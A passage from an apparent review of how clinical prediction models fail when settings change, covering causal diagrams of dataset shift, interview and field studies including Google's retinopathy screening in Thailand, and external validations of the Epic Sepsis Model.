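| Longer transport of samples | Couriers, nurses who take blood | Potassium rises in samples from distant clinics but not in those from the wards |
| New rule on when to order a test | Ward doctors | More results arrive, and a larger share of them are normal |
| Contract to serve more general practices | Laboratory manager | Many new patients appear, mostly with normal results |
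| New criteria for kidney injury | Kidney specialists, clinical coders | Recorded cases rise or fall while blood results stay the same |

No single person could fill in the whole table. The table also shows that the hospital needs to record, with each result, the machine, the reagent lot, the place where staff took the sample and the time. A new analyser and a new group of patients can both change the average creatinine, and they are hard to tell apart without these details. Many of them never reach the dataset a developer sees.

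To test the model against an entry, the team also needs to know how large the change could be. Suppose the biochemist says that a new reagent lot might raise creatinine readings by 10 µmol/L before the laboratory would reject it. If the model is a logistic regression that adds 0.02 to the log-odds for each µmol/L of creatinine, this error adds 0.2 to the log-odds and multiplies every patient's odds by 1.22, even though their kidney function hasn't changed. With an alert threshold of 10%, patients whose predicted risk was between 8.3% and 10% would then trigger an alert. The team can count these patients in its existing data. If they make up 3% of the total, the hospital should expect 30 extra alerts per 1,000 patients.

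The unit change is harmful too, but a simple range check would catch it. An inventory with sizes and dates therefore helps a team decide which entries need a change to the model, which need only an automatic check, and which can wait. It doesn't show how the entries relate to one another, or whether a change would alter the relation between the inputs and the outcome, so experts also need to write down what causes what.

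### Variables, arrows and changes of setting

In the causal diagrams of Butler and colleagues, a circle stands for a variable, possibly one that nobody can observe. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the probability of B if everything else stayed fixed. Leaving out the arrow amounts to claiming that A has no direct effect on B.

A square marks a change of setting. Its value only labels the setting, such as 1 for the training hospital and 2 for a new one, or 1 for the years before Covid-19 and 2 for those after. An arrow from the square to a variable means that the way the variable arises from its causes may differ between settings. A variable without such an arrow should respond to its causes in the same way in every setting.

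In an example from Butler and colleagues, smoking causes lung cancer, which causes weight loss. If the health service extends screening from older smokers and former smokers to a wider group, doctors will find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. An expert would record this as a single arrow from screening policy to weight loss. Anyone who plans to use weight loss as an input can then see that its relation to a cancer diagnosis may change.

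Experts find such problems by tracing the paths that connect each input to the outcome. Two variables are related if one causes the other, directly or through other variables, or if they share a cause. Two causes of the same effect need not be related, but they become related if the dataset contains only cases in which the effect occurred.

Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a model of readmission for heart failure. Heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the general population of their example, but both can lead to a hospital admission. Suppose there are 1,000 people, of whom 100 have severe heart failure and 100 have severe asthma, including 10 with both. A hospital that admits only people with at least one of these conditions has 190 patients. Of the 100 with asthma, 10% have heart failure, and of the 90 without asthma, all do. A model trained on these patients would predict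 a lower risk of heart failure for people with asthma, as if asthma protected against it. At a hospital that admitted all 1,000, the rate would be 10% in both groups, and the model would greatly overestimate the risk for people without asthma. Experts can see this problem in advance from the diagram, which has arrows to admission from each disease and from the hospital's policy.

### Pen marks on photographs of skin

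The clearest of Butler and colleagues' cases is a model that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. The label is the result of a biopsy. Before taking a photograph, clinicians sometimes draw on the skin to highlight a suspicious area, and some do this more readily than others. The diagram has these arrows:

| Arrow | Reason | Same at every clinic? |
|---|---|---|
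| Disease → biopsy result | The laboratory examines the tissue | Yes |
| Disease → appearance of the lesion | Melanoma changes how the skin looks | Yes |
| Appearance → image | The camera records the lesion | Yes |
| Appearance → pen mark | Clinicians mark what looks suspicious | No |
| Clinic → pen mark | Marking habits differ | This arrow is the change of setting |
| Pen mark → image | The camera records the mark as well | Yes |

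The image is linked to the biopsy result by two routes. One runs from the disease through the lesion's appearance to the image. Each step of this route is the same at every clinic, so it provides the stable information the model should learn. The other route runs through the pen mark, whose meaning depends on the clinic. Differences in referral or biopsy practice may also link the clinic to the biopsy result, which would make the model even more likely to use the mark as a shortcut.

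Suppose a clinic supplies 1,000 training photographs of skin lesions, 100 of them melanomas, and its doctors marked the skin by 70 of the melanomas and 45 of the other lesions. A model that used only the marks would give a marked lesion a 61% risk of melanoma (70/115) and an unmarked one a 3% risk (30/885). If doctors at a second clinic mark every lesion before photographing it, the model gives every patient there a risk of 61%. At a third clinic, where nobody marks the skin, it gives every patient a risk of 3%, including those with melanoma. A real classifier would also use the lesion itself, so its errors would probably be smaller, but it would still overestimate risk at the second clinic and underestimate it for melanoma patients at the third.

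Relying on the marks would raise the model's score in a test on more photographs from the training clinic, because doctors there mark what they find suspicious and are often right. An expert who knows that marking habits vary can foresee, without data from other clinics, that the model will fail there.

Developers can also use the diagram to choose a remedy. They can paint over the marks with an image generator and train the model on the edited photographs. They can also use these photographs to check a model, because if a prediction changes when the mark is removed, it depended on the mark. If developers have data from several clinics with different habits, they can instead train the model to ignore features that vary with the clinic. Either way, they have to confirm that enough information remains without the marks. Butler and colleagues reason through this case but do not test it, so it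 does not show how much accuracy a diagram preserves.

### One observed shift, several remedies

In the kidney model example, average creatinine might be 10% higher at a new hospital. This difference has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Why creatinine is higher | Where the setting enters the diagram | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are older | Age | Keep the model, if its training data included enough old people |
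| The analyser reads too high | The step from true to recorded creatinine | Convert the readings to the old scale |
| Doctors test only patients they already suspect of kidney disease | The selection of patients for testing | Correct for the selection, or refit the model on local data |

A drift detector that compares old and new creatinine values can't show whether they differ because of the patients' ages or because of the analyser. If the hospital converted the readings when age was the cause, it would hide true illness from the model, and if it kept the model when the analyser was at fault, it would get false alerts. Someone at the new hospital probably knows which it is.

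The remedy also depends on what data developers can get. In another of Butler and colleagues' cases, a model predicts whether dementia will become severe within two years from a biomarker of Alzheimer's disease and whether the patient takes donepezil, a common drug for the symptoms. A prescription means that severe dementia is probably near if the clinic prescribes donepezil late, but it is a much weaker sign if the clinic prescribes the drug at the first signs of dementia. If developers have no data from the new clinic, the safest course is to drop the prescription from the model and keep the biomarker, which should mean the same in both places. Otherwise, they can keep both and reweight their training cases to match the new clinic's prescribing policy.

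In the asthma example, developers can weight each admitted patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, so that the kinds of patients the strict hospital rarely admits count for more. This requires data on people who were not admitted, which the hospital may not have. The method would not work for the 190 patients above, because nobody without either disease was admitted.

Sometimes the form of a shift makes it easy to remove. In electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity, the reference voltage can drift and add a similar error to all neighbouring channels. Technicians can cancel most of this error without changing the model, by subtracting one channel from another or by subtracting the average of all channels.

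### The cost of removing unstable inputs

Once experts have drawn the diagram, an algorithm can trace the paths. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, call a path unstable if it runs through an unrecorded variable or through the selection of patients, since these can change between sites. Their algorithm starts with all recorded inputs, follows the paths from the outcome, and removes every input it reaches along an unstable path.

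The algorithm can remove too many inputs. In one example, a hospital screens for meningitis, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, raises the risk of both meningitis and heart disease. Doctors prescribe beta blockers for heart disease, and these drugs also lower blood pressure. Beta blocker use is therefore related to meningitis through smoking. The strength of this relation depends on local prescribing habits, so the algorithm removes beta blocker use from the inputs. Without that input, low blood pressure may simply indicate that the patient takes beta blockers, and so may smoke. The algorithm then has to remove blood pressure too, which leaves no inputs.

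Subbaswamy and Saria solve this by estimating what the blood pressure would have been without the drug. If beta blockers lower it by 10 mmHg and a treated patient has a reading of 95, the model receives 105. This adjustment removes the drug's effect from the reading but keeps the effect of meningitis. The method requires that the hospital records the drug and that the drug's effect adds to the effects of other causes.

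The researchers tested the method on hospital records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that disturbs blood clotting. A domain expert helped draw the diagram, which linked sepsis, treatments, chronic conditions and age to a measure of clotting. The researchers set aside a third of the patients as unbiased test data. They then removed about 90% of the treated patients who did not have sepsis from the remaining data, which made treatment look like a much stronger sign of sepsis than it was. They trained one model on all the recorded inputs and another that left out the treatments and used an adjusted clotting measure. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve over 100 repetitions.

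| | Biased test data | Unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded inputs | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Treatments removed, clotting measure adjusted | 0.38 | 0.30 |

This measure depends on prevalence, so some of the fall from left to right may be due to the lower prevalence in the unbiased data (1.4%, compared with 2% in the biased data). Within each column, however, both models were tested on the same patients. The model without unstable inputs was worse by 0.07 in the biased data and better by 0.06 in the unbiased data. If a developer values gains in the two settings equally, removing the unstable inputs is worthwhile only if at least 54% of future use will be in the unbiased setting (0.07 ÷ 0.13). The decision therefore depends on how likely the change is, which the diagram does not show.

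The adjustment must also be accurate. In a simulation of two hospitals, the AUROC of an ordinary model fell from 0.95 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second, while the adjusted model scored 0.96 and 0.97. But when Subbaswamy and Saria added enough random error to the adjusted values, the adjusted model did worse at the second hospital than one that kept the unstable inputs. Butler and colleagues also advise against dropping every unstable input automatically. If a stress test suggests that the loss in a new setting would be small, it may be better to keep the input.

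The researchers created the shifts themselves and knew where they entered, so these results show what the algorithm can do when the diagram is right. They provide little evidence of how well an expert can draw a diagram for changes that have not happened yet.

### Dividing lost accuracy among causes

A diagram is also useful after a model has failed. The previous section used Shapley values to divide a loss of accuracy between two causes, the mix of cases and the error rate. *Why did the Model Fail?* extends this method to divide the loss among all the mechanisms in a diagram, where a mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes.

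The analyst needs labelled data from the old and new settings. For each combination of mechanisms, the analyst reweights the old cases to estimate what the average loss would be if only those mechanisms had changed. Each mechanism's share is again an average over all the orders in which the changes could occur. Three mechanisms have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so large diagrams require approximations.

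If a hospital's patients become older, their creatinine, blood pressure and number of prescriptions may also change. In the diagram, only the mechanism for age has changed, so the entire loss of accuracy is attributed to it. An analyst who compared these variables one at a time might attribute the loss to all of them.

An example in the paper shows why this requires a diagram. Suppose a model predicts that Y is half of X. In one world, Y causes X, and X equals Y plus random noise. In another, X causes Y, and Y equals X plus random noise. If the average of the cause then rises from 1 to 3, the model's mean squared error increases by (1 − 0.5)² × (3² − 1²) = 2 in both worlds. In the first, the whole increase is due to a change in the outcome, and in the second, to a change in the input. It is generally impossible to infer an arrow's direction from data collected in ordinary use, so someone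 who knows the setting has to supply it.

The method requires a correct diagram, mechanisms that change independently of one another, and data on every variable. The last requirement rules out the melanoma diagram as drawn, because nobody observes the disease directly, and the meningitis diagram, because the hospital does not record smoking. The calculation also uses outcomes from the new setting, so it can't begin until the label delay has passed, and staff who know about a new analyser may find the cause sooner by asking around.

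### What a diagram can leave out

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. In the melanoma example, the clinics might also use different cameras. An expert who forgot the arrow from clinic to image would conclude that removing the pen marks was enough, but the model could still fail because the images differ in colour.

Data can expose some of these errors. If a diagram shows that two variables are related only through a common cause, they should be unrelated among cases with the same value of that cause. If they are still related, the diagram needs another arrow or another variable. But different diagrams often imply the same pattern, so a diagram that passes these checks can still be wrong. The checks also use data from existing settings, so they can't show whether the experts have put the square's arrows in the right places for a future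 setting.

Organisational change is harder to draw in a diagram. Butler and colleagues mention clinical protocols, policy targets, the allocation of resources and professional norms, all of which may affect a model as much as a new scanner does. A new target for hospital waiting times, for example, might change which patients nurses see first, which tests doctors order and how carefully staff fill in records. An expert could add a square for the target and draw arrows from it to nearly every variable, but every input would then be unstable, and the diagram would no longer help anyone choose between them. Butler and colleagues suggest studying the institution alongside the formal model. An inventory works better here, because experts can record that the target starts in April and name the manager who knows the details.

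### Whether experts foresee the right changes

Both methods depend on how well experts can foresee changes, which the works above do not measure. The votes behind FUTURE-AI measured agreement among experts, Butler and colleagues reasoned about cases, and Subbaswamy and Saria introduced the shift in their experiment themselves. None of these works compared a list that experts wrote before a release with what happened afterwards, so they don't show how many harmful changes such a list would include.

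A hospital could compare the experts' list with what later happened at little cost. Before release, the experts would write down each change they expect within two years, with a probability. Two years later, someone who had no part in writing the list would record which changes had occurred, listed or not, and which had raised the model's error beyond the tolerance. Suppose the experts listed 20 changes, eight of them occurred, and two of those eight raised the error beyond the tolerance. If three unlisted changes also did so, the experts would have foreseen two of the five harmful changes.

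The probabilities can be scored with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the change occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave all 20 changes a probability of 40% would score 0.24, so experts who could tell likely changes from unlikely ones should score lower.

Each entry has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "the laboratory will replace its main analyser by June" rather than "equipment may change", which will come true in almost any hospital. Whoever scores the entries must also allow for warnings that led the team to prevent the harm. If the experts foresee a new analyser and the team converts its readings, the model's accuracy will not fall, and the forecast of harm will look like a false alarm. To judge the forecast fairly, the hospital would also have to run the original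 model on the unconverted readings, with the output hidden from clinicians.

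## What interviews and field studies show about finding causes

When nobody has foreseen a change, someone has to notice its effects and find its cause. Most evidence on how people do this comes from interviews and from observing staff at work. These studies can show what made people suspicious and whom they asked, but not how common each cause is, because researchers choose whom to interview and participants may recall only the most striking events.

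### Senior doctors on what makes models unreliable

Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations*, interviewed 29 people in ten countries, 17 of them in the United States or France. Nearly all were doctors in senior posts, such as chief medical information officers, who had helped introduce AI in their organisations. The interviews, held between September 2021 and May 2025, averaged about 45 minutes and covered predictive models but not generative AI.

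Participants repeatedly said that changes in clinical knowledge and in the mix of patients make a model less reliable over time. New clinical knowledge can cause concept shift, and a new mix of patients causes at least a covariate shift. Participants also complained that hospitals collect data for treatment rather than analysis, so records are often incomplete and of uncertain origin. This makes causes harder to trace.

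Some participants in the study by Ali and colleagues described how their hospitals look for problems, though the study does not follow any single model from the first sign of trouble to a repair. A French radiologist checks models with a physicist from Philips, one of the hospital's suppliers. An American chief medical officer said that evaluations of new products had revealed many issues, mostly with data, and that the hospital has a forum where clinical data scientists discuss such tools. The accounts of 12 of the 29 participants link such expertise to keeping a model reliable.

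These participants oversee AI projects and are probably not the first to notice when a model goes wrong. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they heard less from nurses and other frontline staff. They stopped when new interviews produced no new themes, but this shows only that senior doctors had little more to add.

Interviews with about 30 people are much better at finding common causes than rare ones. If everyone who has met a cause mentions it, a random sample of 29 people has a 5% chance of missing a cause that one person in ten has met, and a 56% chance of missing one that only one person in 50 has met.

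### Engineers and their alarms

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers who run models. They later published an account of how engineers work, titled *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), where "production" means everyday use. The title is too pessimistic as a general rule, since a small trial could have revealed one of the main failures in the Thai clinics described below.

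*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites earlier research which found that most models in use had no monitoring, and that the monitoring that did exist mostly covered inputs. If that is typical, users will often be the first to notice that a model is failing. The 13 practitioners interviewed for the paper wanted meaningful alarms that did not overwhelm them, along with suggestions for improvement.

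An alarm rarely identifies the cause. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. They found that software does most of the monitoring and alerting, while people still do much of the investigation and response. None of the sources covered a complete system, from the incoming data to the use of the predictions. This limits diagnosis, because a fault in one part can first show up in another. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, only nine include an evaluation in live use, and 45 include no formal evaluation.

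### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The study covered fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as cancer detection, lending and the prevention of wildlife poaching. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem leads to further problems and later does harm. They blame these cascades on working practices that undervalue data quality.

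Sambasivan and colleagues report that cascades had a prevalence of 92%, meaning that 49 of the 53 practitioners had experienced at least one. The share of projects with a cascade could be much lower. If a quarter of projects had one, someone who had worked on nine unrelated projects would have a 92% chance of having experienced at least one (1 − 0.75⁹).

The researchers describe cascades as invisible and delayed, but often avoidable. The delay makes a cause harder to trace, because the people who collected the data may have moved on by the time the model fails. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that data work can involve collectors, annotators and developers, and often database, legal or licensing teams, so the people who can explain a failure may be on a team that the model's engineers have never met. The claim that cascades are often avoidable needs more caution,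 because a mistake is easier to recognise once it has done harm.

Later studies support part of this account. Naveed and colleagues also warn that errors in data preparation can pass unnoticed into an otherwise sound model, and the doctors whom Ali and colleagues interviewed complained about how hospitals record data. But a model will also lose accuracy if clinical knowledge changes, even when the hospital keeps flawless records.

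The right repair also depends on the cause. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that staff can sometimes restore a model's accuracy by correcting technical errors that arose when an information system changed, for example when it adopted a revised data standard. Such corrections would not help a model that reflects outdated medical practice.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

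The fullest account of how people found out why a model fell short comes from Thailand, where clinics tried a Google system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and getting a result could take up to ten weeks. The Google model could, in principle, give one in less than ten minutes.

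The model had done well in earlier tests. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable (clear enough for a diagnosis). The comparison left out the roughly 15% of original images that were not gradable. It could therefore measure how often the model was right about usable images, but not how many patients would go home without a result.

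Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied what happened when nurses used a deep learning system in clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse any image below a certain quality, but nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%, a range that probably reflects differences between clinics.

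Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses when they believed the image showed no disease, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it. The system also had to upload every image for analysis, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

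Accuracy measured only on gradable images doesn't reflect much of this. If the model rejects 21% of images and correctly grades 90% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 71% of all images (0.79 × 0.90).

Nurses were well placed to notice the problem because they saw both the patient and the rejected photograph. Most told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable deciding whether retinopathy was present but didn't know how to judge its severity. A nurse's belief that a rejected image was normal was therefore a good reason to check it, but not proof that the system was wrong. Several nurses also complained that doctors dismissed their assessments, and one said, "They don't believe us." A clinic where this happens may miss the earliest warnings of a problem with the system.

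The researchers changed the study's protocol in response to what they saw. At first, every patient with an ungradable image automatically received a referral. Under the new protocol, eye specialists reviewed these images alongside the patient's medical records to check whether a referral was necessary. The team also began designing new workflows with local medical staff. Options included training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

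*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for specialists who reviewed the same images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. This suggests that the main harm in the clinics came from missing results and needless referrals rather than wrong diagnoses.

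However, 31.5% of the patients received a referral for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This combined figure doesn't show whether the new protocol spared anyone an unnecessary journey. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

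### Tracing a cause through the system

Naveed and colleagues divide a monitored system into layers because a fault can start in one layer and appear in another. The problems in Thailand arose in four places.

| Part of the system | Problem in the clinics | First cue |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Poor light made some photographs hard to read | The system rejected many images |
| Model | Many ordinary clinic photographs fell below its quality threshold | It rejected images that nurses considered normal |
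| Network and servers | Slow uploads | Patients waited for hours and complained |
| Use of the output | Automatic referral after a rejection | Patients had to travel to appointments that nurses thought unnecessary |

A monitor that scored only the model's diagnoses would have missed all four problems. Counting rejected images at each clinic would have quickly revealed the high rejection rate, but explaining it still required watching nurses at work. The nurses could explain the delays, and eye specialists with access to medical records could judge which patients needed a referral. The new protocol dealt with the needless referrals without fixing the lighting, so the best available fix may be in a different part of the system from the cause.

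Analysts can also be the first to notice a problem. Singh and colleagues saw a sharp fall in a readmission model's accuracy in one group of patients and traced the errors to a difference in data extraction. Their method could only be used once outcomes were known, whereas the Thai nurses saw the rejections immediately.

A hypothetical case shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. Nurses report more false alerts from the kidney model described in the previous section. An analyst plots the alerts by day and finds that they jumped on a Tuesday, then sorts them by laboratory analyser and finds the jump in samples from only one of the two. A gradual rise on both analysers would have suggested a change in the patients instead. The laboratory manager checks the log and sees that the analyser started using a new reagent lot that Tuesday.

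The biochemist then measures 40 stored samples with both the old and new reagent lots. If the new lot gives higher readings, the laboratory can correct them and see whether the extra alerts stop. Without this test, the staff might blame the reagent for a problem that started on the same day but had another cause.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes guiding such searches with maps similar to the causal diagrams that experts draw before release. But published field studies seldom record a search from start to finish. The Thai reports identify the cues and some of the changes that followed, but don't measure how much each change helped. The interview studies mostly give participants' general impressions. There are too few complete cases to estimate how long a search typically takes or how often the first explanation is wrong.

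### Changes that somebody already knew about

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a commentary on the Thai study, argues that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights. Nurses presumably knew that their rooms were dark and their internet connections slow. But the commentary acknowledges that the researchers did fieldwork before and after the launch, so a failure to talk to the clinics can't be the whole explanation.

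Probably no one had all the knowledge needed to foresee the problem. The nurses knew the lighting in their clinics, but only the developers knew the quality threshold, and they didn't know what photographs from each clinic would look like. A nurse could have described her room accurately without anyone realising that its lighting might be a problem.

The developers could have combined the two by running the model's quality check on a few photographs from each clinic. At a rejection rate of 21%, a batch of 20 photographs would contain about four rejected images on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. The nurses would have to take the photographs during an ordinary working day, because extra time for each patient would make the rejection rate look too low.

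The people who ran the screening programme could provide other information. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models used there, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. A developer can ask for such a list before choosing training images and add it to the inventory of things that may vary.

Some changes happen only because a model is deployed. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that introducing AI sometimes led to unanticipated changes in how clinics educated and scheduled patients. Nurses could not have described these changes in an interview before the launch.

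Doctors can partly foresee the changes in clinical knowledge that Ali and colleagues heard about. They know that guidelines will change, but often not when or how. A hospital can prepare by making one person responsible for comparing each new guideline with the definitions of the model's inputs and labels.

Interviews held after a failure can be unreliable evidence of what people knew beforehand, because someone who knows the outcome may feel that they saw it coming. Dated notes from earlier interviews are better evidence. If a nurse mentioned the dark room before the launch, the developers had the information and did not act on it. If she mentioned it only afterwards, they may never have asked, or she may not have realised that it mattered until the system began to reject her photographs.

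## Tests at sites the model was not trained on

The Thai nurses noticed the rejected photographs because they were in the room with the patients. External validation looks for such failures more systematically, by comparing a model's accuracy at a new site with the developer's figures. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in April 2020, is a good case because independent researchers have tested both versions, at more than 20 hospitals in all. It is also widely used. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

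### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Epic built it on data from 405,000 encounters (visits or hospital stays), as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company's documentation put the AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

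*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as a sepsis case if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Of these stays, 2,552 (7%) were sepsis cases. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

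At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases, so about one alert in eight was correct. It missed the other 1,709 cases. Wong and colleagues found that doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged.

Jercich reports that Epic disputed the findings and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but it would raise the share of cases the model misses above two-thirds and leave the AUROC unchanged.

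### Labels and inputs that favoured the developer's figure

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan study, gives two reasons why it found Epic's tool less accurate than Epic had reported. Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic and the Michigan researchers define sepsis and its onset differently.

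Version 1's use of antibiotics as a predictor made this worse. Patients usually get antibiotics because a doctor already suspects an infection, so part of the score reflected the doctor's own judgement, which is useless as an early warning to that doctor.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the model's accuracy, again at Michigan, depended on when its scores were taken. The University of Michigan summarises the results in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with scores from before a blood culture was ordered.

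A test that uses Epic's kind of label can give a result close to Epic's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. So the difference between Epic's range and the 0.63 found in Michigan is a poor estimate of how much accuracy the model lost by moving there. Some of the difference, perhaps most, arose because the Michigan researchers tested the model on a harder task.

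### An average over eleven sites

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The reported total of 922,754 patients is a count of hospital stays, so anyone admitted twice is counted twice. Nine of the eleven sites, with 87% of the stays, came from a single research letter.

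The review estimates that 99.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. This measure of heterogeneity, I², would be high even if the hospitals differed only slightly, because chance has almost no effect in samples this large. The individual results are more informative. They run from 0.54 to 0.72, and all eleven are below Epic's range.

A prediction interval is a better guide to what a single hospital can expect than the confidence interval, which describes the average. If the eleven AUROCs are treated as coming from a random sample of hospitals, a rough 95% prediction interval for the next hospital is 0.50 to 0.79. That range runs from no better than chance to as good as Epic said the model would be.

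Across the nine sites in the letter, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A higher prevalence of sepsis doesn't lower the AUROC by itself. The researchers suggest that the model did worse because sepsis is harder to recognise in very ill patients, who may have similar symptoms for other reasons.

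### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2, released in 2022, replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also tune it on their own past patients. The February 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model before using it. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition at every site. To make the sites comparable, they found the score threshold at each that detected 60% of the cases.

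| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and version 2 performed better than it at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 0.07 to 0.14. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is fairer than comparing version 2 with the pooled 0.65, because the pooled studies covered patients admitted to hospital, while the new study also included people who visited an emergency department and went home.

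Such visitors raise the AUROC because they are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above an admitted patient without sepsis 75% of the time, and above someone who goes home 97% of the time. If half of the people without sepsis go home, the AUROC is 0.86. If 80% do, it is 0.93, although the model is no better at telling either group from patients with sepsis. The effect can be large. In Dutta and colleagues' data from nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

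This could account for part of the spread in AUROC among the four systems. The two sites with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, probably had the largest share of short visits, since their median encounter lasted 0.2 days, compared with 0.9 days at Michigan and 1.25 days in Oregon.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but not the best positive predictive value. Sepsis was so rare there that four in five alerts were false. If sepsis had been as common as at the Oregon site, and the model's sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth had stayed the same, about half of the alerts would have been correct.

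The 60% sensitivity also omits some patients with sepsis. In the first hour, version 2 gives no reliable score until a complete blood count result is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If the model could not warn about any of them, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

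### Copying another hospital's threshold

A hospital that installs version 2 has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and might copy another hospital's. Michigan's threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would see fewer alerts but catch fewer cases, because only some of the patients who reach 14 also reach 37. If half of the patients caught at 14 reached 37, for example, sensitivity would fall to 30%. If Emory adopted Michigan's 14, it would catch more cases but also get more false alerts.

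Local tuning doesn't solve this problem, since all four systems had tuned their models and the thresholds still ranged from 14 to 37. Tuning may even add to the problem, because it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a score of 30 need not mean the same thing at two sites. The score isn't a probability either, and Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

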